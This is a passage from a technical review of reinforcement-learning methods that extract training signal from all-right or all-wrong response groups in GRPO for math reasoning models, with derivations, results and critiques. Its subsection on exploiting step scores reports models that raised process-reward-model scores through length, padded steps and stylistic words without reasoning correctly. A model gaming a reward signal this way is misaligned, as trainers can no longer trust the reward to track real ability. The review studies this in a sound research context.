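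AVSPO makes this correction only when the ACR exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5. At each step the threshold moves by 1% of its distance from the current ACR, towards the ACR if the average reward has risen and away from it if the reward has fallen. The group in the example would get its −0.73 only after the threshold dropped below 0.4.

### What a constant advantage does on average

Suppose the trainer gives every response in an all-wrong group the same advantage, c. The group's update is then c times the average score of its responses. The average score of a wrong response is S₋ = −∇p/(1 − p), as shown earlier, and a group is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Counting every other group as zero, the mean update is

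(1 − p)^G × c × (−∇p/(1 − p)) = −c(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p

For a penalty, c is negative, so this is a positive multiple of ∇p. Penalising all-wrong groups therefore raises the pass rate in expectation, even though none of the responses shows how to solve the problem. Making wrong responses less likely as a whole leaves more probability for right ones.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* and connect it to pass@G, the chance that at least one of G responses is right. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)^G, and its gradient is G(1 − p)^(G−1) ∇p. A penalty of −1 on all-wrong groups therefore performs gradient ascent on pass@G, with the gradient divided by G.

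The same steps work for all-right groups. A right response has an average score of ∇p/p, and a group is all right with probability p^G, so the mean update is

p^G × c × ∇p/p = c p^(G−1) ∇p

Assigning a positive advantage c to every response in an all-correct group raises the pass rate p. The expected policy gradient from these groups is c/G times the gradient of p^G, the probability that all G responses are correct, so the update increases that probability.

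Assigning an advantage to all-wrong groups helps little on the hardest problems. As p falls, the factor (1 − p)^(G−1) approaches 1, but ∇p = p S₊ shrinks towards zero. At p = 0 the mean update is exactly zero and only noise remains, as with any fixed baseline.

### How large the penalty should be

All-wrong groups also add noise at every other pass rate. Suppose most of the noise comes from differences between responses with the same verdict, whose scores have variance v. A mixed group with k right responses gives a GRPO update with variance σ²(v/k + v/(G − k)), which simplifies to v/G for any k. An all-wrong group with advantage c gives an update with variance c²v/G. When the pass rate is low, all-wrong groups far outnumber mixed ones, so even a moderate penalty can make them the main source of noise.

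The table shows the effect of adding a penalty of −0.73 to ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. The last column gives the penalty size with the best signal-to-noise ratio.

| Pass rate | Average update | Noise | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% larger | 18% larger | 0.27 |
| 5% | 21% larger | 43% larger | 0.14 |
| 1% | 26% larger | 171% larger | 0.03 |

The figures for rewarding all-right groups at pass rates of 90%, 95% and 99% are the same, by symmetry. Even the best penalty improves the ratio by less than 3% at any pass rate, because a wrong response to a problem the model nearly always fails carries very little information. A large benefit in practice would have to come from something this calculation leaves out. For example, penalties might keep the model's outputs more varied, or the larger updates might speed up a run whose learning rate was too low.

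### How well AVSPO works

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps with AVSPO and with filtering, using three random seeds for each method. The first row gives the model's scores before training.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Rollouts relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.8% | 86.3% | none |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Dropping unanimous groups | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
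| DAPO (dynamic sampling) | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

On MATH-500, AVSPO leads dynamic sampling by nearly six points, several times the spread between seeds. In five-seed runs on four other models, AVSPO beat GRPO by 5.9 to 8.6 points on the same test. The averages from those runs match the results the paper presents as single runs to the decimal in all sixteen cases, so the main results are probably averages too.

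They also applied the correction to each kind of unanimous group separately, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds. GRPO scored 58.6% on MATH-500. Correcting only all-wrong groups raised this to 63.2%, correcting only all-right groups raised it to 60.8%, and correcting both raised it to 67.2%. The gain from correcting all-wrong groups was about twice the gain from correcting all-right ones, and correcting both gained 8.6 points, more than the 6.8-point sum of the separate gains.

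AVSPO also appears to reduce the ACR by 58% to 63%, but this is weak evidence that the model learned better. Adding invented values to a group makes its standard deviation nonzero, so if the ACR is counted after this correction, it falls even if the model doesn't improve. The separate tests suggest that it is counted afterward. Applying the correction only to groups whose answers were all correct cut their reported share from 15.2% to 4.2%, although making correct answers even more likely should have produced more of these groups.

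A more serious problem is that GRPO lowered the GSM8K scores of all six models, with the 7B model falling from 86.3% to 65.3%. With AVSPO, five of the six still scored lower than before training. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, since He and colleagues tried two prompts on each untrained model and kept the better result. But AVSPO recovered just 4 of the 21 points the 7B model lost, and it may be limiting damage from a poor training setup instead of teaching the model more mathematics.

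The GRPO baseline also looks weak on MATH-500. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B model with ordinary GRPO and reached 76.2%, more than AVSPO's 74.1%. They used the full MATH training set for 20 passes and allowed 3,072 tokens per response, while the AVSPO runs used 500 problems and 1,024 tokens. AVSPO might add much less to a stronger setup.

The comparison of different invented values raises a further doubt. In an all-wrong or all-right group, these values can change only the single advantage that all the responses share. Setting all six values in the worked example to 0.5 would change that advantage from ±0.73 to ±0.87. Yet the 1.5B model scored 63.5% on MATH-500 with constant values of 0.5 and 67.2% with evenly spaced values. Either the method is very sensitive to the size of the advantage, or chance and other differences between the runs explain much of the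 gap. Apparently no one has independently replicated AVSPO yet, and a replication in a stronger setup would be more useful than further variants.

### Scaling by entropy

RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts) gives different tokens in the same response different advantages. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, leave mixed groups as they are in GRPO. For a token t in a unanimous group, they replace the zero advantage with

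all-right group: A_t = αH_t

all-wrong group: A_t = −α(H_max − H_t)

H_t is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point, H_max is the highest entropy in the response, and α is 0.1. The trainer treats the entropies as constants when computing gradients.

Suppose token entropy is 2.0 where a response chooses a method, 0.5 where it chooses a phrase, and 0 where it copies a number. If every response in the group is correct, these tokens get advantages of +0.20, +0.05 and 0. If every response is wrong, they get 0, −0.15 and −0.20.

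Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens tend to be the points where a solution branches. Rewarding them reinforces good decisions without further reinforcing routine text. Sparing them in wrong responses lets the model return to the same branch later and continue it differently. The large penalty on routine tokens has less effect than its size suggests, because the score of a token that the model was almost certain to choose is close to zero. The penalty matters mainly when the model was nearly certain of one token but sampled another, which may well be a mistake.

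With this scaling, the update no longer follows ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate. That gradient is a sum of contributions from each position in the response, and a constant advantage multiplies them all equally. RL-ZVP's reward for all-right groups instead multiplies each contribution by the entropy at its position. The resulting update would still raise the pass rate if each position had its own parameters, but a language model shares parameters across positions, so an increase isn't guaranteed.

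The formula for all-wrong groups departs further, because H_max depends on the whole response. A wrong response with one very uncertain token gets larger penalties throughout. At p = 0, unlike a constant penalty, RL-ZVP's penalty does not average to zero, and it steers the model towards responses with lower peak entropy, whether or not they are closer to being right. Entropy did fall steadily in the RL-ZVP runs, although the rewards for all-right groups could also have caused that. Response length can introduce a similar bias into AVSPO, which divides each response's loss by its length. A long wrong response then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so on an unsolvable problem the average update favours longer responses.

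### RL-ZVP's results and an outside test

Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's problem set. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks for runs with equal numbers of gradient updates.

| Method | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B rollouts | 8B accuracy | 8B rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 1.0× | 49.9% | 1.0× |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 2.5× | 49.6% | 5.3× |
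| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 1.0× | 55.1% | 1.0× |

RL-ZVP's lead over dynamic sampling is small on the smaller model, but RL-ZVP needed far fewer rollouts. With similar numbers of rollouts, its lead on the 8B model grows to 20 points, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the signal because dynamic sampling made only 32 updates, against 1,056 for RL-ZVP. The model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling used up its rollouts searching for mixed groups. GRPO's accuracy on the 8B model also dropped sharply in the first 200 updates before recovering, so part of RL-ZVP's advantage there may come from avoiding this drop. On several benchmarks, the scores come from each run's best checkpoint on that same benchmark.

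The gain depends heavily on α. On three benchmarks, the 1.7B model averaged 49.9% with α = 0.1, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Halving α removed the gain, and tripling it left the model a point below GRPO. Replacing the entropy terms with a flat +1 or −1 gave 46.9%, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that entropy scaling is essential. But a flat advantage of 1 is much larger than a typical αH_t, and the noise calculation suggests such large advantages do harm, so a flat advantage of about 0.1 would be a fairer comparison.

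Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from RL-ZVP when they used it as a baseline for their own method in *Beyond Entropy*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. RL-ZVP and GRPO both averaged 61.0% on four mathematics tests, slightly below the model's 61.5% before training. When three tests of general knowledge and logic were included, RL-ZVP averaged 60.7% and GRPO 62.5%. Scoring by the best of 16 attempts can miss improvements in single-attempt accuracy, the main measure in the original RL-ZVP experiments.

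Xu and colleagues object to using entropy as a signal, since it can be high either because a model has several good alternatives or because it is confused. Their method, CPO, computes the ratio of each token's probabilities with and without the reference answer in the prompt. In a unanimous group, the token's advantage is the logarithm of this ratio times a constant. They checked the signal by having the model continue its responses from selected tokens. When the reference answer had cut a token's probability to a tenth or less, about 48% of the continuations were correct, compared with 57% when it had not changed the probability.

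CPO averaged 70.2% on the seven tests. But it also changes the advantages in mixed groups and shows the model more than a right-or-wrong verdict, so we can't tell from this result how much using unanimous groups contributed. Yu and colleagues use a related idea in EP-GRPO, setting the size of each token's advantage in a unanimous group by how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

### One invented success

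NGRPO includes one invented reward of 1 when computing each group's mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group of eight, each response then gets an advantage of −1/√8, or about −0.35. An all-right group still gets zero, because the invented reward equals the real ones. In a mixed group with one right response in eight, the right response's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, while each wrong response's goes from −0.38 to −0.53. The advantages in a mixed group now sum to a negative number instead of zero, so on balance they push down the probability of the sampled responses.

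Nan and colleagues clip decreases in a token's probability at 16% and increases at 24% to limit the risk from so many negative updates. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method's single-attempt accuracy was 76.7% on MATH-500, half a point above GRPO, and 10.9% on AIME 2025, about one point above GRPO. The gains were larger when the model had many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 60% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 53% for GRPO, although this is a difference of two problems out of 30.

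Most of NGRPO's improvement over GRPO came from changes other than its use of all-wrong groups. Nan and colleagues summarise accuracy over all numbers of attempts in a single score, which rose from 28.3 with GRPO to 31.3 with NGRPO on AIME 2025. A version that left out all-wrong groups but kept the other changes reached 30.5. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the all-wrong groups accounted for 1.7 points of a 5-point gain.

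Larger penalties did worse. Using four invented rewards would give all-wrong groups an advantage of −0.71, close to AVSPO's −0.73, but it reduced the AIME score to 28.9, little better than GRPO. This doesn't directly conflict with AVSPO's result, because the invented rewards also distort mixed groups, which AVSPO leaves unchanged.

### A fixed reference point

The simplest approach drops the group mean and gives every right response +1 and every wrong one −1. Nie and colleagues call this the Sign advantage and write it as A = 2r − 1, where r is the reward. It is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of ½ and a doubled step, so its average update is exactly 2∇p for any group size. *AGPO* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for wrong responses to a group-relative advantage, so only the penalty remains in an all-wrong group.

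Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. Over seven seeds, the Sign advantage reached 73.8% accuracy, while the group-relative baseline reached 28.4%, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. The gap was smaller with groups of eight, where Sign reached 85.8% and the baseline 81.7%.

The 45-point gap probably has little to do with mathematical ability. In a separate test on 200 questions, with sampled responses of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model was right 81.4% of the time, the baseline 85.3% and the Sign advantage 93.2%, so the gap between the last two was 8 points. The main test, which always took the most likely token, may have penalised the untrained model's format or length. Training limited responses to 256 tokens, which strongly favoured short answers.

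The Sign advantage's improvement over the baseline also failed to carry over to a harder test, MATH-500. Models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with the Sign advantage and 32.3% with the baseline. The three baseline seeds all scored between 32% and 33%, but the Sign seeds scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%. Nan and colleagues likewise saw a run collapse when they used fixed advantages of −1 and +0.1, although the same approach beat GRPO in their final comparison.

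*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares GRPO with two fixed baselines on science questions. A baseline of 1 penalises wrong responses and ignores right ones, while a baseline of 0 rewards right responses and ignores wrong ones. Both led to about the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO, so using the all-wrong groups brought no visible benefit on these questions. In Heckel and colleagues' Countdown experiments, however, removing the penalty on all-wrong groups lowered performance.

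The Sign advantage did not improve the weakest model that Nie and colleagues tried, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 17.4% on GSM8K both before and after training. They attribute this to pass rates close to zero on most problems, where the average effect of a penalty disappears. That explanation fits the formula, but they didn't run GRPO on this model or measure its pass rate on each problem, and 200 training steps may have been too few.

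## Rewarding partial progress

When every rollout in a group is wrong, the simplest penalties are the same for a solution that fails on its last line as for one that fails on its first. A finer reward can give these rollouts different scores, so that their advantages are no longer all zero and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The drawback is that the ranking of wrong attempts then depends on something other than the final-answer check.

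### Four wrong answers scored two ways

One solution to the earlier problem of finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 has four steps: find that 7¹² leaves remainder 1, reduce the problem to 7⁴, find that 7² leaves remainder 10, and square 10 to get 9. Four rollouts might all end in a wrong answer but complete different numbers of these steps before their first mistake. The step reward is the fraction of steps completed before that mistake.

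| Rollout | Steps completed | Outcome reward | Advantage | Step reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |

The step rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.28, which gives the advantages in the last column. The ranking is sensible, but every token in D gets +1.34, including those in the failed last step. This is slightly more than a right answer gets when three rollouts in eight succeed. Giving each step its own advantage can avoid this problem, but it still requires a way to measure how far a wrong solution got.

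### Scoring steps with a trained model

A process reward model (PRM) is a second neural network that scores each step of a solution. It learns from human ratings of steps, or from automatic estimates of how often a model reaches a correct answer when it continues from a given step. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only for groups in which every answer is wrong. Groups with both right and wrong answers keep their GRPO advantages, and groups with only right answers still get zero. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answer for 46% of MATH prompts and 83% of DAPO's prompts, so these would have needed the PRM.

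VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the same rollout. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose a perfect PRM gives 1 to each step completed before the first mistake and 0 to the rest. Rollout D then has scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and sums of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The three correct steps get advantages of +2.56, +1.48 and +0.40, and the failed step gets −0.67.

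Summing the rewards from each step onward can favor earlier steps even when all steps are equally good. If the PRM gives 0.8 to every step of every four-step rollout, the sums are 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, and normalizing them gives advantages from +1.34 for the first step to −1.34 for the last. A rollout with more steps also has larger sums.

The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on MATH.

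| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| The same product, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages in every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups made the largest difference. With a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised average accuracy from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of the relative gains on individual tests. A rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one test, AMC, counts as 84%. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and AMC accounts for more than two-thirds of the 3.0-point gain.

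Another experiment tested all-wrong groups. After one pass of GRPO, there were 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model had failed on every attempt, and the experiment trained on those alone. Average test accuracy was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. The PRM therefore supplied a useful signal where GRPO had almost none. But the share of correct answers on the hard training problems stayed close to zero with all three methods, so the benefit appeared on other problems.

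### How models exploit step scores

The product of step scores performed badly as the only reward because the model learned to get high scores from the PRM without reasoning correctly. On the hard problems, the PRM used in training gave its responses an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for VeriGate's. A second PRM, which neither method had trained against, gave its responses 0.03 and VeriGate's 0.14. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time. The wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer, have more steps, and overuse certain stylistic words.

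PRMs are also least reliable on hard problems, where all-wrong groups are most common. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to DAPO's harder problems got low scores.

VeriGate's main defence is to let the verifier decide whenever a group is mixed. Its advantages also provably stay the same if every sum in a group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. This rules out fewer exploits than it seems to. A style that adds 0.1 to every step score adds 0.4 to the first sum of a four-step rollout but only 0.1 to the last, so the advantages change. A style that only some rollouts use still gives them an edge over the others.

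### Sampling the success rate after each step

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does not use a trained scorer. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the current policy reaches the right answer from there. The trainer estimates this probability by sampling K continuations, nine by default, and taking the fraction that succeed. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

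Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time. In one wrong rollout, the first step raises the chance of success to 60%, the second lowers it to 50%, and the third ends in a wrong answer. If each step's advantage is the change in the chance of success, the advantages are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, so the first step gets credit even though the rollout failed. They add up to −0.3, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial 0.3. The intermediate values always cancel, so this method only redistributes credit within a rollout. It makes the gradient estimate less noisy but leaves its expected value unchanged.

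This method fails completely when the pass rate is zero. Let v(s) be the value of a partial solution s, and π(s) the probability that the policy writes it. Averaging over all partial solutions with the same number of steps gives the pass rate:

p = Σ π(s) v(s)

No term in this sum is negative, so if p = 0, then v(s) = 0 for every partial solution that the policy can write. The advantage of every step is therefore

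A = v(after) − v(before) = 0 − 0 = 0

An excellent first step gets the same advantage as a useless one, no matter how many continuations the trainer samples. Prakash and Buvanesh found that VinePPO and a related method failed on a graph-search task of this kind, which the next section describes.

When the pass rate is low but above zero, VinePPO's advantage estimates are noisy. If a step raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, there is a 69% chance that all nine continuations from before it and all nine from after it fail, which makes the estimated advantage zero. Otherwise the estimate will usually be at least 1/9 in size, more than five times the true difference of 0.02. A ten-step solution also needs about 90 continuations. Some of them may solve a problem that the original group failed, but VinePPO uses continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

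The extra sampling helped on problems that the model can sometimes solve. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, and VinePPO was more accurate than both PPO and GRPO. Each iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. PPO did worse partly because its critic was poor at comparing steps. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Both models had already received supervised training on the same kinds of problem, and the experiments didn't separately test groups in which every sampled answer was wrong.

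### Measuring progress with a different solver

When the policy being trained can't finish a solution, another policy might be able to. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) credit each step with the resulting change in the success rate of a second policy, the prover. They train a network to predict this change and add its prediction to the outcome reward.

One simple prover makes K attempts with the original policy and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability v, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K, the earlier formula for at least one success in K attempts. With K = 4, a step that raises v from 1% to 3% raises the prover's success rate from 3.9% to 11.5%, so the reward for the step is 0.075 instead of 0.02. On an easier problem, a step that raises v from 60% to 80% raises the prover's rate only from 97.4% to 99.8%, so the reward shrinks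 from 0.2 to 0.024. The prover therefore gives progress on hard problems more weight relative to progress on easy ones. But at v = 0 the formula gives 0 for every K, so this prover can't help with a problem that the policy never solves, which requires a prover with abilities that the policy lacks.

A very strong prover doesn't work either. It succeeds from almost any starting point, so its success rate hardly changes from one step to the next. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps with a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate. The policies learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

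With provers of suitable strength, the method improved the accuracy of Google's two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma models by more than 7% over training on outcome rewards alone. It also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Setlur and colleagues then tested the models on problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of them than the one trained on outcomes. This was their closest test of all-wrong groups, but the starting model may still have had a small chance of solving these problems. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

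### Partial credit from the verifier

The verifier can also give partial credit if it has more than one answer to check. In SCOPE-RL, Liu and colleagues have a teacher model split each training problem into ordered sub-questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of a group's eight rollouts solve the original problem, the trainer samples eight new ones with the sub-questions, but not their answers, in the prompt. If a rollout answers k of the m sub-questions before its first mistake, its reward is

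½ × k/m + ½ × f

where f is 1 if every sub-answer and the final answer are right, and 0 otherwise. Sub-answers after a mistake earn nothing, so the model can't collect credit by guessing the later ones. With four sub-questions, two wrong rollouts that get through one and three of them earn 0.125 and 0.375.

Training on 2,400 of DAPO's problems this way raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tests to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO. Without the sub-questions, the average was 56.9%. Part of the gain may come from the sub-questions putting the teacher's plan in the prompt, although Liu and colleagues report that, of the parts of the reward, the rule about earlier mistakes contributed most. They didn't test all-wrong groups separately, and groups with up to three successes also get new rollouts.

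A second stage of SCOPE-RL applies the same idea to correct answers. Another language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful or as one of four kinds of flaw, so responses can earn different rewards even when every answer in the group is correct. This shortened the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while accuracy rose slightly to 66.4%.

Rewarding the format is the simplest kind of partial credit, but it teaches only the format. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, splits its reward into several components. The format error rate was about 28%, which kept the format reward varying at every observed step. In a mathematics run, a format reward could prevent zero gradients in the same way without providing any information about the mathematics. Format rewards can still be worthwhile early in training, when a model fails mostly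 because it doesn't present its answer properly.

### Signals from the model's own probabilities

Two methods from 2026 separate wrong rollouts without a second model or extra answers to check. Chen and colleagues call theirs ISPO. For each rollout, it computes how much the reasoning T raises the model's own probability of the answer A to question Q:

(log π(A | Q, T) − log π(A | Q)) / (number of tokens in A)

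ISPO rewards reasoning that strongly supports the answer when the answer is right and penalises it when the answer is wrong. A second term rewards wrong rollouts in which the model was uncertain at important tokens. When every rollout in a group is wrong, ISPO therefore favours those that combine this uncertainty with reasoning that does little to support the answer. This may discourage confident mistakes, but it doesn't measure progress, and rollout D in the earlier example could rank last. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gradient doesn't necessarily point towards correct answers.

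With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO left no group without a gradient and made each training step only about 4% longer. Average accuracy on five tests was 55.4%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. Chen and colleagues also tracked the prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong at an early checkpoint, and the model trained with ISPO later solved more of them. These are the relevant prompts, but ISPO also changes the rewards in mixed groups, which may have caused the improvement. A run that used the extra rewards only in all-wrong groups would show whether it did.

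EP-GRPO, from Yu and colleagues, compares the policy with the reference model. In an all-wrong group, it starts by giving each token a weight proportional to

−log(π/π_ref)

EP-GRPO then standardises these weights among tokens at a similar stage of their responses. Tokens that training has made more likely tend to get a penalty, and tokens that it has made less likely tend to get a reward. If x is π_ref/π, the weight is log x, which is close to −(1 − x), the weight from the KL penalty, when x is near 1. EP-GRPO therefore pulls the model back towards the reference when every answer in a group is wrong. When every answer is right, the sign reverses and the model moves further away. The weights don't depend on how close a wrong answer came to being right.

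On five tests, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 18.1% with GRPO and 22.9% with EP-GRPO. Removing the rule for unanimous groups lowered EP-GRPO's average to 20.5%, so the rule seems to help, though each setting was run only once. The comparison does not separate all-wrong groups from all-right ones. Yu and colleagues also saw occasional sharp spikes in gradient size, which they attribute to this rule.

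### How a tiny difference becomes a full-size advantage

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes small partial rewards dangerous. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, but one gets a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for a neater layout. The mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the advantages are

bonus rollout: (0.01 − 0.00125)/0.0033 = +2.65

other rollouts: (0 − 0.00125)/0.0033 = −0.38

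When all eight rollouts are wrong and one earns a small bonus for neat layout, GRPO gives the same advantages as when one rollout is right and seven are wrong. The trainer therefore reinforces the neat layout as strongly as a rare correct solution. The bonus has little effect in a mixed group. If one of the other seven rollouts is right and earns 1, the wrong rollout with the bonus gets an advantage of −0.35 and the other wrong ones get −0.38.

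A small weight on partial rewards therefore limits their influence in groups that mix right and wrong answers, but not in groups where every answer is wrong. ISPO multiplies its two extra signals by 0.5 and 0.1, partly to keep them from overwhelming the outcome reward. In an all-wrong group, however, dividing both weights by 100 would leave the advantages unchanged.

One simple remedy is not to divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does this, so the rollout with the bonus gets an advantage of only 0.00875. Another is to add a larger constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.08, while a single real success in a group of eight still gets 2.03. Either change also weakens partial rewards that are small but informative, so the trainer has to decide how large a difference must be before it counts.

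### What partial credit does to the goal

Even an accurate partial reward can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy solves a four-step problem 20% of the time and otherwise completes no steps, while a second always completes exactly three steps. If the reward is the fraction of steps completed, the first averages 0.2 and the second 0.75, so training favours the policy that never solves the problem. If partial credit is cut to a tenth of this size and a full solution still earns 1, the averages become 0.2 and 0.075, and the order reverses. But if rewards are then divided by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, the cut has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong.

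Reinforcement learning has a classical way to add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The trainer assigns each partial solution a number Φ, called its potential, and rewards each step with

Φ(after) − Φ(before)

In potential-based reward shaping, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total bonus is the potential Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is the same for every finished response, all responses to a prompt get the same bonus and their ranking doesn't change. But GRPO compares total rewards, so a group of all-wrong rollouts still gives no gradient. A single reward per response can separate wrong answers only by pushing the policy toward some of them over others.

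Rewarding steps individually doesn't remove this conflict. When the pass rate is zero, its gradient is also zero, so any method with a nonzero average update must be optimizing a different objective. VinePPO keeps the original objective and therefore gets no gradient. Setlur and colleagues get one from a capable prover because they credit each step only with the change it makes in the prover's success rate. If they also credited the step with all later changes, the total would be the final reward minus the prover's success rate before the step, which is the outcome reward with a baseline.

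The argument for accepting a different objective is that it may be needed only temporarily. In VeriGate, the verifier replaces the PRM as soon as a group contains a right answer, so the PRM only has to guide the model to its first right answers. This works only if better wrong answers eventually lead to right ones, which almost never happened in the runs that used only hard problems.

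## Getting first successes on problems the model never solves

GRPO gets no gradient from a problem with a pass rate of zero, even with more weight or more rollouts, and a pass rate of one in 100,000 is little better in practice. Such problems may be common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO's training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

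The main remedies add something that the model doesn't produce by itself: an easier problem, a hint or a worked solution.

### Exploring harder without help

Qu and colleagues first tried to find successes without outside help. They collected 256 problems that a model had failed 128 times each, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They then trained the same model on these problems using several methods meant to encourage exploration.

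One method tested was an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the model for spreading its next-token probabilities more widely. With this bonus, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. Entropy rose out of control early in training and never came back down.

Raising the upper clipping limit didn't help either. *DAPO* had raised this limit to stop entropy from falling, but on the hard problems entropy grew far too much. Qu and colleagues think this happens because a few gradient steps can't make a whole rare solution likely. The steps mostly raise the probability of a few of its tokens, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that many different continuations can follow. The model becomes less certain of its usual text without learning the correct solution.

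Razin and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with a much older model on a question-answering task. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10, while higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses reached at most 0.08. More random text is unlikely to contain a right answer when there are so many possible responses.

Qu and colleagues also trained directly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is meant to encourage variety by giving wrong responses some credit when another response in the group is right. If one of n responses is right, the version they used gives each wrong response a fraction

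(k − 1)/(n − 1)

of the right one's reward. With eight responses and k = 4, that is 3/7. With k = 8, all eight responses earn the same reward and the group gives no gradient. An all-wrong group earns nothing for any k, so the method can't produce a first success. In the experiments, larger values of k lowered both average accuracy and the share of hard problems solved.

### How easy problems can crowd out hard ones

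Qu and colleagues tested whether skills from easier problems carry over to hard ones by adding 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems than when it trained on them alone, but it soon levelled off at a lower accuracy. Final single-attempt accuracy on the hard set was 13.6% with the hard problems alone, 8.2% with the 256 easier problems added, and 2.2% with about 1,000 added.

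They attribute this to ray interference, a term that Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2019. Reinforcement learning improves a model fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, that progress can slow learning on the others.

The gradient formula from earlier shows how this could happen. The gradient of a pass rate p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average scores of right and wrong responses. Take one hard and one easy problem, and suppose that this difference has length 1 for both. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two differences, and write h = p(1 − p) for the hard problem and e = p(1 − p) for the easy one. A small step along the sum of the two gradients changes the hard problem's pass rate in proportion to

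h(h + ce)

If the hard problem's pass rate is 0.5% and the easy problem's is 60%, h is 0.005 and e is 0.24. If c is −0.05, a very slight conflict, the bracket is 0.005 − 0.012 = −0.007, so the hard problem's pass rate falls. If c is +0.05, the bracket is 0.017, and the hard problem improves 3.4 times as fast as it would alone. The effect fades as the model masters the easy problem, because e approaches zero, but by then the hard problem's pass rate may be even lower.

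Qu and colleagues tested the idea by training a model on a single hard problem, alone or paired with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the model earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it learned the problem quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning substantially. They judged relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problem texts, and matched the related and unrelated problems for difficulty. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of adding a related easy problem. The main text describes training as slightly faster, while a figure caption describes it as much slower than training on the hard problem alone. The experiment covers very few problems.

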